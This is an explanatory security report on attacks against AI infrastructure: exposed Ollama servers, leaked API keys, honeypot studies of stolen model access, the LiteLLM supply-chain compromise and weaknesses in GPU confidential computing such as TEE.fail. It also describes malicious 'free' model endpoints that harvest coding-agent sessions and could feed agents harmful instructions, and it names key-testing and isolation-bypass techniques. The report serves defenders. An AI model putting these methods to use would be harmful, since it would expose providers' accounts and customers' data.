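An ordinary Ollama installation accepts connections only from its own machine. If the owner changes one setting from 127.0.0.1 to 0.0.0.0, it accepts them on all network interfaces. Ollama doesn't check API keys, so anyone who can then reach the server can use all its functions.

Owners may make this change for ordinary reasons, such as using the model from a laptop on the same network or connecting a chat interface that runs in another container. Hou and colleagues, like Cyera, wrongly describe Ollama as open to the network even without this change.

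Exposure is easier to overlook in containers. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so a server there has to listen on all interfaces to be reachable from outside. Ollama's official container image does this, which may be why accounts of Ollama's default listening address differ. When the operator maps a host port to the container, Docker opens that port on all the host's addresses by default. To limit access to the host itself, the operator has to specify 127.0.0.1 in the mapping.

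A home router or cloud firewall may block connections from the internet to a server that listens on all interfaces, but a rented server with a public address may have no such protection. Censys notes that many hosting companies with open Ollama servers publish tutorials on installing such software.

An open server can also expose functions other than answering prompts. Hou and colleagues listed 158 functions that the 15 programs offer over the network, including 28 for managing models, such as loading or deleting them. They tested samples of the servers they had found, and many allowed sensitive operations without a key.

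### How keys leak

Many keys leak through source code. A developer writes a key into a program to get it working, then uploads the program to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Removing the key in a later version doesn't help, because the project's history still contains it.

Configuration files for AI tools leak keys in the same way. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software and data. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the setup steps for popular MCP servers include putting keys directly in a configuration file. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it tested them.

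Notebooks are documents that save code together with whatever it printed, so a key that someone displayed once to check it can remain in the output after they delete it from the code. Hou and colleagues also found 24,531 servers for Jupyter, the most common notebook software, on the public internet, though some presumably asked for a password.

Environment variables keep keys out of the code, but developers often store the values in a `.env` file in the project's directory. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, reports that developers frequently include this file by mistake when they copy the whole directory into a container image. Others write keys into the Dockerfile. Docker can store these keys in the image's settings. Docker Hub, the main site for sharing images, shows those settings on a public page, so a thief can read the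 keys without downloading the image.

Logs can contain keys if a program records each request, including the header that carries the key. Attackers can also put keys there. In March 2025, attackers altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, a popular add-on for GitHub's automated build service, so that it wrote the secrets of projects that used it to their build logs. Anyone can read these logs if the project is public.

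Crash reports may include environment variables or a copy of the program's memory. Developers often send them to an outside company for analysis or attach them to public bug reports. Bleeding Llama let outsiders get similar data from an Ollama server without a crash.

Some websites call a model provider directly from the visitor's browser. This puts the API key in the page, where any visitor can find it with the browser's developer tools. Disguising the code doesn't prevent this, because the browser must still send the real key. The website's own server should keep the key and make the call.

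### A deleted key that stays in the image

Suppose a developer builds an image for a small chat service. The project directory contains the program and a `.env` file with an API key. The developer copies in the whole directory, notices the mistake and adds a build step that deletes the file:

| Layer | Build step | What the layer stores | Is `.env` visible in the container? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start from a basic Linux image | The Linux system | No |
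| 2 | Copy the project directory | The program and `.env`, with the key | Yes |
| 3 | Delete `.env` | A marker that hides `.env` | No |

A layer cannot alter the ones below it. When Docker starts the container, it stacks the three layers, and the marker in layer 3 hides the file, so a developer who looks inside the running container won't find the key.

However, the developer uploads all three layers to the registry, and everyone who uses the image downloads all three. Layer 2 is an ordinary archive, so anyone can unpack it on its own and read the key without special access or a security flaw.

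The developer should have excluded the file from the copy. Rebuilding the image without the file protects only the new version, because other people may already have the old one. Once the image has been public, the only dependable remedy is to cancel the key.

### What the large studies found

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets that developers added to public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%. These AI secrets included 113,000 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

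GitGuardian recognizes many keys by a fixed pattern, such as the characters they begin with. For passwords and other secrets that have no standard format, it uses machine learning and tries to filter out harmless text. It added 105 patterns in 2025, many of them for AI services, so some of the 81% may reflect better detection. It reprocessed its older data with a new filter for false alarms, but doesn't make clear whether it also searched that data for all the new patterns.

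A researcher can test whether a key is valid by sending it to the service it belongs to and checking whether the service accepts it. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. For secrets from 2025, the figure was 77%. Both percentages cover only secrets that GitGuardian had already confirmed as valid, not all leaked secrets. Of all the secrets it found in the MCP files, under 9% were valid.

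Morag's study for Flare, another company that sells leak detection, covered images uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025. Flare unpacked the images and searched their files and settings for 15 types of key. It found 10,456 images that contained at least one key, and 42% of those contained five or more. AI keys were the most common, with almost 4,000 found. But seven of the 15 types were AI keys, so the study doesn't show that AI keys generally leak more often than other secrets.

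Morag does not give the total number of images Flare searched, so readers cannot calculate what share contained keys. The count of almost 4,000 AI keys covers only the more serious findings, which came from just 205 Docker Hub accounts, so it may include repeats. One freelancer's account held 70 collections of images, many with the same kind of file full of clients' keys.

According to the study's summary, 75% of developers failed to cancel or replace their leaked keys, but the body reports that about 25% removed the key from the image within a day or two, and that most of these left the key itself active. Morag doesn't explain how Flare measured the 75%, so it shouldn't be read as the share of keys that still worked.

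GitGuardian also searched self-hosted Docker registries that companies had left open without a login. It found 23,000 secrets, 15% of which worked. About 18% of the images contained at least one secret. Some registries went offline within weeks, but in several cases the keys they had exposed still worked.

*Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, an earlier academic study by Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), found secrets in 8.5% of 337,171 images from Docker Hub and 8,076 privately run registries. The difference between this figure and GitGuardian's 18% does not show that leaks became more common, because GitGuardian looked only at open private registries, while most of the images in the earlier study came from Docker Hub.

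Most of the secrets in the 2023 study were private keys, which servers use to prove their identity. It found 52,107 of these and only 3,158 API secrets. Dahlmanns and colleagues then scanned the internet and found 275,269 servers that relied on the leaked private keys, so they could show that the keys were in use without having to log in to any server. The number of open registries they found changed quickly, from 8,076 on August 1, 2022, to 5,656 five days later.

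| Study | Sample | Secrets found | AI keys | Evidence that keys worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, GitHub | New public code in 2025 | 28.65 million | 1,275,105 | 64% of those valid in 2022 still worked in 2026 |
| GitGuardian, registries | Open, self-hosted registries in 2025 | 23,000 | Not given | 15% worked |
| Morag | Docker Hub images from November 2025 | At least one in 10,456 images | Almost 4,000 | No clear figure |
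| Dahlmanns and colleagues | 337,171 images, mostly from 2022 or earlier | 55,265 | Not given | 740 private keys in use on 275,269 servers |

A valid key doesn't prove that anyone has misused it, and the harm it could do depends on what it gives access to. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets carry little risk, for example because they belong to test systems. By contrast, Morag describes a GitHub token in a public image from a company that adapts AI models for customers. The token gave full control of the company's code, so an attacker could have changed software that those customers used. Keys that researchers can't test may be just as dangerous, and GitGuardian says that 46% of the critical secrets it finds have no automatic test.

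### Leaks that public scans miss

Scans of public sites can't reach a company's private code, chat messages or laptops. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of its customers' internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public repositories. Companies that buy secret detection may not be typical, but developers are probably less careful with code they expect to stay private. Of the leaks GitGuardian found inside companies, 28% were only in tools such as Slack and Jira, where employees often paste keys while fixing an urgent problem.

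In late 2025, a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through JavaScript packages and collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analyzed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. More than half of the machines were automated build systems, which often hold the keys for publishing a company's software. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build output and the caches of development tools, so deleting a key from the project's code would have left most copies in place.

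## Honeypots and reports of stolen model access

A scan can count open servers and leaked keys, but it can't show whether a thief has found them. To find out, researchers set up honeypots that pose as open model servers and plant decoy keys that raise an alarm when someone tries to use them. Most of the public evidence on LLMjacking, the use of someone else's model account or server without permission, comes from these honeypots and decoy keys.

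### How a decoy model server works

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a decoy Ollama server with no model behind it. The decoy accepts the same requests as Ollama and replies in the same format. It also adds delays, because a real server takes time to load a model. A visitor who picks a model that is supposedly not in memory waits almost a minute, and a simulated download of an eight-billion-parameter model takes more than eight minutes.

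The simpler version of the honeypot gives the same reply to every prompt. The other remembers which models a visitor has added or deleted, solves simple sums and repeats words on request, because most visitors ask for little else. Both versions ran in a commercial cloud and on the researchers' university network for 84 days from June 29, 2026, and logged 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

About 79% of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its Ollama version. Another 19% contained prompts or other input for a model, mostly arithmetic such as 7 times 8. Fewer than 2% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models, but these included the clearest attacks. Some visitors gave a file path as a model's name, hoping to read cloud credentials or login keys. Others tried to install cryptocurrency miners or to create models that asked users for Bitcoin. The decoy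 never executed anything it received, so all of these attempts failed.

The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total, while a typical address sent two or three. Some visitors were also harmless, including the Shodan and Censys scanners.

Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment that an outside researcher documented in April 2026. The decoy was a Raspberry Pi, a cheap credit-card-sized computer, set up to look like a powerful AI server. It held 500 saved answers from a real Qwen model and returned the most suitable one for each prompt. Shodan found it within three hours, and visitors began probing it an hour later.

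Over the next month, the decoy received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of them aimed at AI software. In the last week, visitors made 175 attempts to use the model. During the experiment, one visitor wanted help with a microprocessor's technical documentation and another wanted an erotic novel.

The researcher saw no attempts to run code on the machine or gain root access. Kaspersky finds this surprising and suspects gaps in the logging. The suspicion is reasonable, because Elzer and colleagues recorded such attempts, and a decoy run by the network company Akamai caught a program that opened a backdoor and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

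### Finding access and testing it

A thief who wants model access can look for an open server or a key to a paid account. Open servers are easy to find with the search engines researchers use, while keys take slightly more work. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) records how one thief used automation to collect them.

Fake web servers offered `.env` files containing Amazon cloud credentials as bait. Using the credentials triggered an alert but gave no access to anything. On August 29, 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Within ten seconds, it tried one or more of them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. It made 19 requests to the cheapest text model in Amazon's Nova family, and Amazon refused them all.

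Five more addresses made the same kind of visit over the following days. The thief's script also looked for the files where Claude Desktop, Cursor and other AI tools keep their settings. It disguised itself as well-known web crawlers, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, presumably because many site owners let these through. Amazon refused every request, so it's unclear whether the thief wanted to sell the keys, use them or find out what else they opened. The experiment does show that replacing leaked keys once a night would be far too slow.

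Thieves test a key before relying on it, and they can do so without running the model. In the case that gave LLMjacking its name, the attackers asked for an answer with a length of minus one token. Amazon's service always rejected the request, but the error message showed whether the key had access to the model. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, points out that an account's owner can watch for the resulting error.

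People looking for open servers test them with short prompts instead. GreyNoise's decoys most often received "Hi" (32,716 occurrences), followed by a question about the number of states in the United States (27,778), according to its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*. The reply to such a prompt is often enough to confirm that a model works and to suggest which one it is, and the question looks harmless in a log. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, also found the states question in his own decoy's logs. He reads it as a search for open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

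### The estimate of $46,000 a day

Sysdig, a cloud security company, published Brucato's report in May 2024. The attackers broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a web framework, and took its cloud credentials. Their script could check keys for ten AI services. It also checked whether the account's owner was recording prompts, since Amazon did not store them by default.

The script referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that passes requests to many model accounts while hiding the keys from users. Someone with a pool of stolen keys could use it to sell access. Brucato considers the script's reference to the program evidence of a financial motive, although he did not observe a sale.

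The report is best known for its estimate of the cost to a victim, which rests on Amazon's prices and limits for Claude 2 at the time:

500,000 tokens per minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens = $8 per minute

$8 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 per day

This is a worst case, as Brucato states, not a bill that anyone received. The thief would have to use the full allowance in four of Amazon's regions at once, every minute of the day. The calculation also uses an average price. Input tokens cost $0.008 per thousand and output tokens $0.024, so the same number of tokens would cost $23,040 if they were all input and $69,120 if they were all output.

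Sysdig later raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that Sysdig counted over 85,000 requests to Bedrock on July 11, 2024. At that volume, a $100,000 bill would mean about $1.18 per request, which is possible with very long prompts but high for ordinary chat. By then, thieves had also begun to enable models that account owners had never turned on, so even an owner who used no AI could be billed for it.

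These figures do not apply to a hijacked server that runs its own model. Its owner pays for electricity and loses computing time, but is not billed per token. However, Ollama can also forward requests to cloud models, and about 9,600 of the requests that Elzer and colleagues recorded asked for such models. An owner who has connected a paid account could be charged for such requests.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

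Stolen model access is easier to sell if someone else finds it, tests it and handles the customers. Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe such a business in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. They observed it between December 2025 and January 2026 through a honeypot run by their employer, Pillar Security.

Automated scanners first listed open model servers. Usually two to eight hours after a public scan, machines linked to the marketplace contacted those servers to try placeholder keys, list the models and assess the quality of their answers. The marketplace offered more than 30 model providers through a single interface, at 40–60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

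Cohen and Fogel trace the marketplace to someone who uses the name "Hecker", partly because the name appeared on its administration page. Their evidence linking the marketplace to the testing of open servers is stronger than their evidence that it sold any particular victim's access. Some of the access it sold may have come from stolen keys or from accounts opened with false details.

Pillar's decoy recorded about 35,000 sessions, which the company gives as an average of 972 a day. The numbers don't quite fit the period of "over 40 days" that it also gives:

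35,000 sessions ÷ 972 per day = 36 days

35,000 sessions ÷ 40 days = 875 per day

The difference is small and may come from days when the decoy was offline. A larger problem is that people attribute all 35,000 sessions to Bizarre Bazaar, when they came from several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, which connect models to other software. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between this campaign and the marketplace.

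They interpret the probing as preparation for moving deeper into companies' networks. This is plausible because an open MCP server may let a stranger read files or run commands, while an open model server usually only answers prompts. But so far the decoy has recorded only searches for MCP servers, not a break-in through one.

GreyNoise's decoys recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, and two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days. Pillar identifies one of those addresses as the marketplace's testing machine. The two companies therefore confirm each other's observation of that machine, but adding their totals would count some activity twice.

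Buyers of cheap access take a risk too, because whoever runs the server can read what they send. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarizes an experiment, published by the SANS Internet Storm Center in August 2026, in which strangers found a decoy server and passed it on as a "free" model. A real programming assistant then connected to it and sent its conversation history, the contents of its working directory and a list of the tools it could use. A criminal running the server could have kept this data and sent back harmful instructions.

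The strangers had also given the decoy the names of popular models, according to Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026). Elzer and colleagues may have seen an earlier stage of the same trick. They recorded 172 instructions telling a model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, which are far more capable. A reseller could use such an instruction to pass off a small stolen model as an expensive one.

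### Open servers that run attack tools

On June 12, 2026, Sysdig watched someone connect a hacking tool to an open Ollama server. Clark (2026) explains in *LLMjacking evolved* that the tool used the server's model to work out which software a target was running, which known flaws might apply and what to try next. Ordinary code carried out the steps and checked whether they had worked.

Sysdig could reconstruct the design because the tool sent its full instructions with every request. The tool gained new functions during the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours, so its developer was probably still writing it. It also requested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama doesn't host. Clark concludes that the developer had redirected a tool built for paid services to a free server.

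Every target was on a private network, and the applications were made-up practice sites. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, but using the server without permission was not legitimate. The case therefore documents stolen computing power and an unfinished tool, but no victim of the tool.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes earlier cases, from March to May 2026, in which three operators used the company's decoy servers in the same way, two of them with automated penetration-testing tools. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* adds that some hijacked servers were used to attack other people's live systems. Such an attack could be traced back to the owner of the open server.

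Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their decoys to attack others. The decoys could only do sums and repeat phrases, so a tool that needed a working model would have stopped using them quickly.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a popular gateway to many model providers. It holds a key for each provider, so a thief who gains access to one gateway may get a dozen keys. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM.

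They started with Trivy, a tool that developers use to check their software for known flaws. Attackers had compromised Trivy on March 19, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM's chief executive and its chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give their understanding of what followed:

1. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy on each new version. It did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up a compromised one.
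2. All steps of the build shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing LiteLLM were in its environment variables. The malicious Trivy could read them, although a security scan had no need for them.
3. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two false versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public store from which most Python developers install software. They never had to change LiteLLM's public source code, so anyone who inspected the code there would have found nothing wrong.

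The first version had malicious code hidden in the gateway program. The second also contained a `.pth` file, which Python processes whenever it starts, so the code could run even in a program that never used LiteLLM.

The malware searched for environment variables, login keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and credentials for the three largest cloud providers. Its other targets included records of typed commands and cryptocurrency wallet folders (Willison, 2026). It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it could spread through Kubernetes clusters.

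Accounts differ on how long people could install the false versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on March 24. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. An early report, InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), put the downloads at over 40,000.

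PyPI's figures are probably right. It ran the quarantine, and the first user report reached it 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, by which time the malware would already have been gone on LiteLLM's account. The usual rate of installation also rules out the shorter period:

1,700 installations per minute × 40 minutes = 68,000 installations of all versions

That is well below 119,000 but consistent with the lower figure of 40,000. Neither number is a count of victims, because automated systems often install the same package many times a day, and some of those systems hold no valuable keys.

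Users of LiteLLM's cloud service were safe, as were customers who used its official container image, which installs pinned versions of its components. Others could be affected without having chosen LiteLLM, because another package had installed it. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or updated it between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their version. This window is wide enough that the dispute over the exact times doesn't affect the advice.

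Victims had to replace every credential on the affected machine, including cloud and database credentials unrelated to AI. LiteLLM replaced its publishing credentials, separated the steps of its build system and began moving to short-lived credentials. PyPI recommends that developers set their tools to ignore any release less than a few days old, with exceptions for security fixes. A three-day delay would have kept out both false versions.

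### Flawed gateways and open clusters

The malware could reach a gateway that accepted no connections from the internet, but later attacks on LiteLLM needed an exposed gateway with a known flaw. Zenity's decoys recorded attackers exploiting a critical LiteLLM vulnerability within five days of its disclosure. Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure* reports hundreds of attempts over six weeks and a coordinated campaign against CVE-2026-35029, a flaw in the gateway's administration interface that the developers have since fixed. Wiz's decoys attracted similar attacks. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that some attackers tried to steal credentials from memory, where keys remain readable even if the operator keeps them out of files.

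The ShadowRay campaigns exploited a missing login in Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. Anyone who could reach Ray's interface for submitting jobs could run code on the cluster. Ray's developers disputed that this was a vulnerability (CVE-2023-48022), because they intended Ray only for trusted networks. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using the interface for about seven months to mine cryptocurrency and copy credentials, including keys for AI services. In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign in which attackers used hijacked clusters to help attack other clusters.

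| Case | How attackers got in | Who was at risk | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM compromise | Malicious release | Anyone who installed the newest version that day | Fixed versions, or a delay before installing new ones |
| LiteLLM access flaws | Requests to a flawed gateway | Exposed gateways without the update | Prompt updates; restricted access |
| ShadowRay | Job interface without a login | Exposed Ray clusters | Restricted access |

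ShadowRay is stronger evidence of harm than the decoy studies because the clusters belonged to real organizations. The LiteLLM malware also ran on real machines, but nobody has published how many AI keys it took or how much thieves ran up in charges with them.

### Attacks and losses that decoys miss

Decoys mostly attract automated visitors that try every address. An attacker who wants a particular company's model or customer data has no reason to visit an anonymous server running a free Llama model. The intruders at NHN Cloud, for example, went after a provider with many real customers. Skilled attackers may also recognize a decoy and leave. In the experiment Kaspersky describes, one scanning tool added abstract questions in the third week to tell a working model from a decoy returning saved answers.

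A decoy also has no customers, no private prompts and usually no bill, so it can't measure the losses from a theft. Those figures would have to come from victims or the providers that bill them.

Most of the published counts come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they report:

| Source | Sells protection? | Period | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | No, a university | 84 days in 2026 | 290,887 requests to four decoys |
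| Kaspersky | Yes, but an outside researcher ran the decoy | One month | More than 113,000 requests, 23% aimed at AI software |
| GreyNoise | Yes | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions |
| Cohen and Fogel | Yes | About 40 days | 35,000 sessions |

The companies' interest probably affects their wording more than their data. GreyNoise calls all 91,403 sessions attacks, although it believes security researchers were behind one of the two campaigns it describes. The university's results support the companies' main point that strangers quickly find an open model server and check whether it works. They also give less cause for alarm than the more alarming reports do, since only 19 of the roughly 56,000 requests for a model's output asked for plainly harmful material, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

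## Tests of stronger isolation and what it costs

In an ordinary container, a tenant's code can reach the host's kernel and NVIDIA's driver directly. Operators can add isolation in three ways. gVisor handles most system calls itself, Kata Containers gives each pod its own virtual machine, and confidential computing is designed to keep out the host's owner as well. Of the three, only confidential computing has detailed published measurements of how much it slows language model serving, and the loss of throughput ranges from almost nothing to more than a third.

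### gVisor and the calls it has to forward

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, sends a container's system calls to the Sentry, an ordinary process that does the work of a kernel. When an inference server allocates memory, starts a thread or opens a network connection, the Sentry handles the call with its own code. The Sentry makes only a small set of calls to the host's kernel, and a seccomp filter blocks any others. Most Linux kernel exploits fail in this sandbox because the attacker can't reach the flawed code.

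The Sentry can replace much of Linux but not NVIDIA's driver, which controls physical hardware through a large and mostly undocumented set of commands. gVisor therefore forwards these commands to the host's driver through a component called nvproxy, which checks each `ioctl` command against a list of supported ones and rejects any that aren't on it. For the rest, nvproxy copies the command's data out of the container, substitutes the real file handles and passes the result to the driver.

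This gives a tenant less of the driver to attack, but nvproxy still has to forward every command that CUDA needs, including any that triggers a flaw. NVIDIA also changes the commands between driver versions, and each gVisor release supports only certain versions, so an operator may have to wait for a new gVisor release before installing an urgent driver update.

Once the driver has set up a GPU for a process, CUDA can send work to the hardware through mapped memory, without a system call, so gVisor should slow GPU-heavy work only slightly. For the same reason, gVisor can't stop a tenant's GPU program from flipping bits in memory or timing another tenant's work. It also doesn't contain the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs outside the sandbox, as Wiz showed with CVE-2024-0132.

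### A virtual machine with its own GPU

Kata Containers starts each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Kubernetes uses Kata as a container runtime, so operators can keep their images and most of their configuration.

The host gives the VM a GPU through passthrough, which assigns the whole device to that VM. The host attaches the GPU to a stub driver that reserves it, and the hypervisor presents the GPU to the VM. The IOMMU confines the GPU's memory accesses to that VM's memory. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) warns against installing the normal GPU driver on the host, because that driver could claim the GPU and prevent passthrough.

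NVIDIA's driver then runs in the guest's kernel. If the toolkit also runs in the guest, a flaw in either gives an attacker control of a VM that held only the attacker's own work. To reach another tenant, the attacker needs a second flaw, such as PwnEscape, that allows escape from the VM to the host.

The GPU's firmware also stays on the card when the operator reassigns the card to another tenant. An H100 accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, but signed firmware can still have bugs, and a tenant given the whole GPU can send it almost any command.

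A VM slows inference somewhat even without encryption. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on Intel processors and measured an overhead of 1.8% to 5.4% for an ordinary VM compared with the bare machine. They could not repeat this comparison on a GPU because their rented GPU came as part of a VM.

### How confidential computing releases a key

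An ordinary VM protects the host from the tenant, but not the reverse. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that software on the host can access the GPU's control registers and memory even after passthrough. A dishonest administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the host, could use this access to copy a model.

Confidential computing adds encryption and a way to check the machine before trusting it. The server's main processor must support it too, through Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025). A customer who wants to run a private model would go through roughly these steps:

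1. The processor starts a VM and encrypts its memory with a key that the host never receives. It also signs a report on the software it loaded.
2. The NVIDIA driver inside the VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys for everything they send each other.
3. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. The signing key derives from a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip. A verifier checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and that the measurements match its published values.
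4. The customer's key service checks the reports from the processor and the GPU. If both are acceptable, it releases the key that decrypts the model.
5. The VM decrypts the model and encrypts it again for the GPU. It puts the result in a staging buffer, ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory.

The checks in steps 3 and 4 are called attestation. Prompts and answers pass through the same kind of buffer as the model does, so the host can access only encrypted data.

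Attesting the VM isn't quite enough on Kubernetes, because an administrator can normally run a command inside any pod, including one in a confidential VM, and see the decrypted data. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) therefore attests the application as well and releases keys only to it. It also disables memory dumps in the guest. The system was no slower than an ordinary confidential VM, though several of its developers work for companies that sell such services.

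### What NVIDIA's design leaves exposed

NVIDIA publishes little about how its confidential mode works. In 2026, Gu, Valdez and colleagues investigated it on an H100 by modifying the open parts of the driver and recording what passed through memory the host could read (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

They found that confidential mode hides most of the GPU from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% of the register locations they read returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what all of these 1,042 locations do, so outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

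The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left much of the accompanying information readable. A hostile host could see when the driver issued commands and might reorder, repeat or drop them. The time taken by larger transfers also revealed something about their size. None of these weaknesses exposed a prompt or model weights. However, the part of CUDA that moves users' data is closed source, so the researchers could only infer how it protects that data.

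Confidential mode improves the clearing of GPU memory between virtual machines. According to NVIDIA, once a driver's session with the GPU ends, the GPU cannot start another until a reset has wiped it. Wang and Oswald found that earlier research designs often neglected this step. But Gu's team found that when the driver cleared freed memory during normal operation, the signals reporting a finished wipe were unprotected, so a hostile host might forge them.

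Data in an H100's memory is not encrypted. The GPU relies on blocking access to it, because NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections inside. Researchers disagree about whether the newer Blackwell generation encrypts GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that it does, but they had no Blackwell card to test in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues write that it doesn't, and argue that encrypting every access would be too slow. Neither group tested this, so it is safer to assume that model weights in Blackwell memory are readable.

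When a model spans several GPUs, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between them on Blackwell cards but not on Hopper cards such as the H100. The host can still shut down a confidential VM at any time, because the design does not guarantee availability.

### TEE.fail

Attestation depends on signing keys staying inside the processor. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted such keys with an attack called TEE.fail. A TEE (trusted execution environment) is the protected area that confidential computing creates.

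Researchers placed a small device between a DDR5 memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The processors encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way each time, so an attacker can build a dictionary of known values and their encrypted forms, then use it to work out secret keys without breaking the encryption itself.

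The researchers used a stolen Intel key to forge an attestation report containing nonsensical measurements. The forged report still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The attack also undermines NVIDIA's protection, although it doesn't extract a key from the GPU. The VM holds the keys to the GPU's encrypted traffic, and the customer relies on the processor's report to confirm that the VM is protected. An attacker who can forge that report can run the work in an unprotected VM. The customer's key service would then send the model's key to the attacker.

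TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, SecurityWeek reports, and control of its operating system kernel, according to Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Another tenant or a remote intruder would not normally have both, but a data-center employee or anyone who seizes or tampers with the machine might. Reported attack times range from three to fifteen minutes.

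Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that its technology is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware update. Both positions are consistent with the companies' stated threat models, but many customers buy confidential computing because they don't trust whoever runs the data center. Those customers still have to choose a provider with good physical security, and should check that an attestation report comes from a processor in that provider's data center.

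### The measured cost of serving a model

Published measurements of confidential mode differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Study | GPU and software | Model and load | Throughput lost | Added delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2025 | H100, vLLM | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% | Not given |
| Schambach and colleagues, 2026 | H200, TensorRT-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B, 128 tokens in and out, batches of 1 to 64 | About 26–39% | 35–74% |
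| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once | 38.9% | 51% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | B200, modified SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% | Not given |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Eight B200s, modified SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | About 3% | Not given |

The H200 row needs a correction. Schambach and colleagues report a throughput "overhead" of 35.0% to 62.8%, which looks like the share of throughput lost. But their delays per token rose by only 35.2% to 73.9%, and a 62.8% loss would have meant a much longer delay. The figures fit better if they describe how much faster the unprotected server was:

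1 ÷ 1.350 = 0.74, a loss of 26%

1 ÷ 1.628 = 0.61, a loss of 39%

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, offer the best explanation for the wide range. Calculations on the GPU itself were hardly slower. The cost came from communication, because each piece of work sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with vLLM, the server sent about 185 pieces for each step in which it produced new tokens:

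185 × 12 microseconds = 2.2 milliseconds per step

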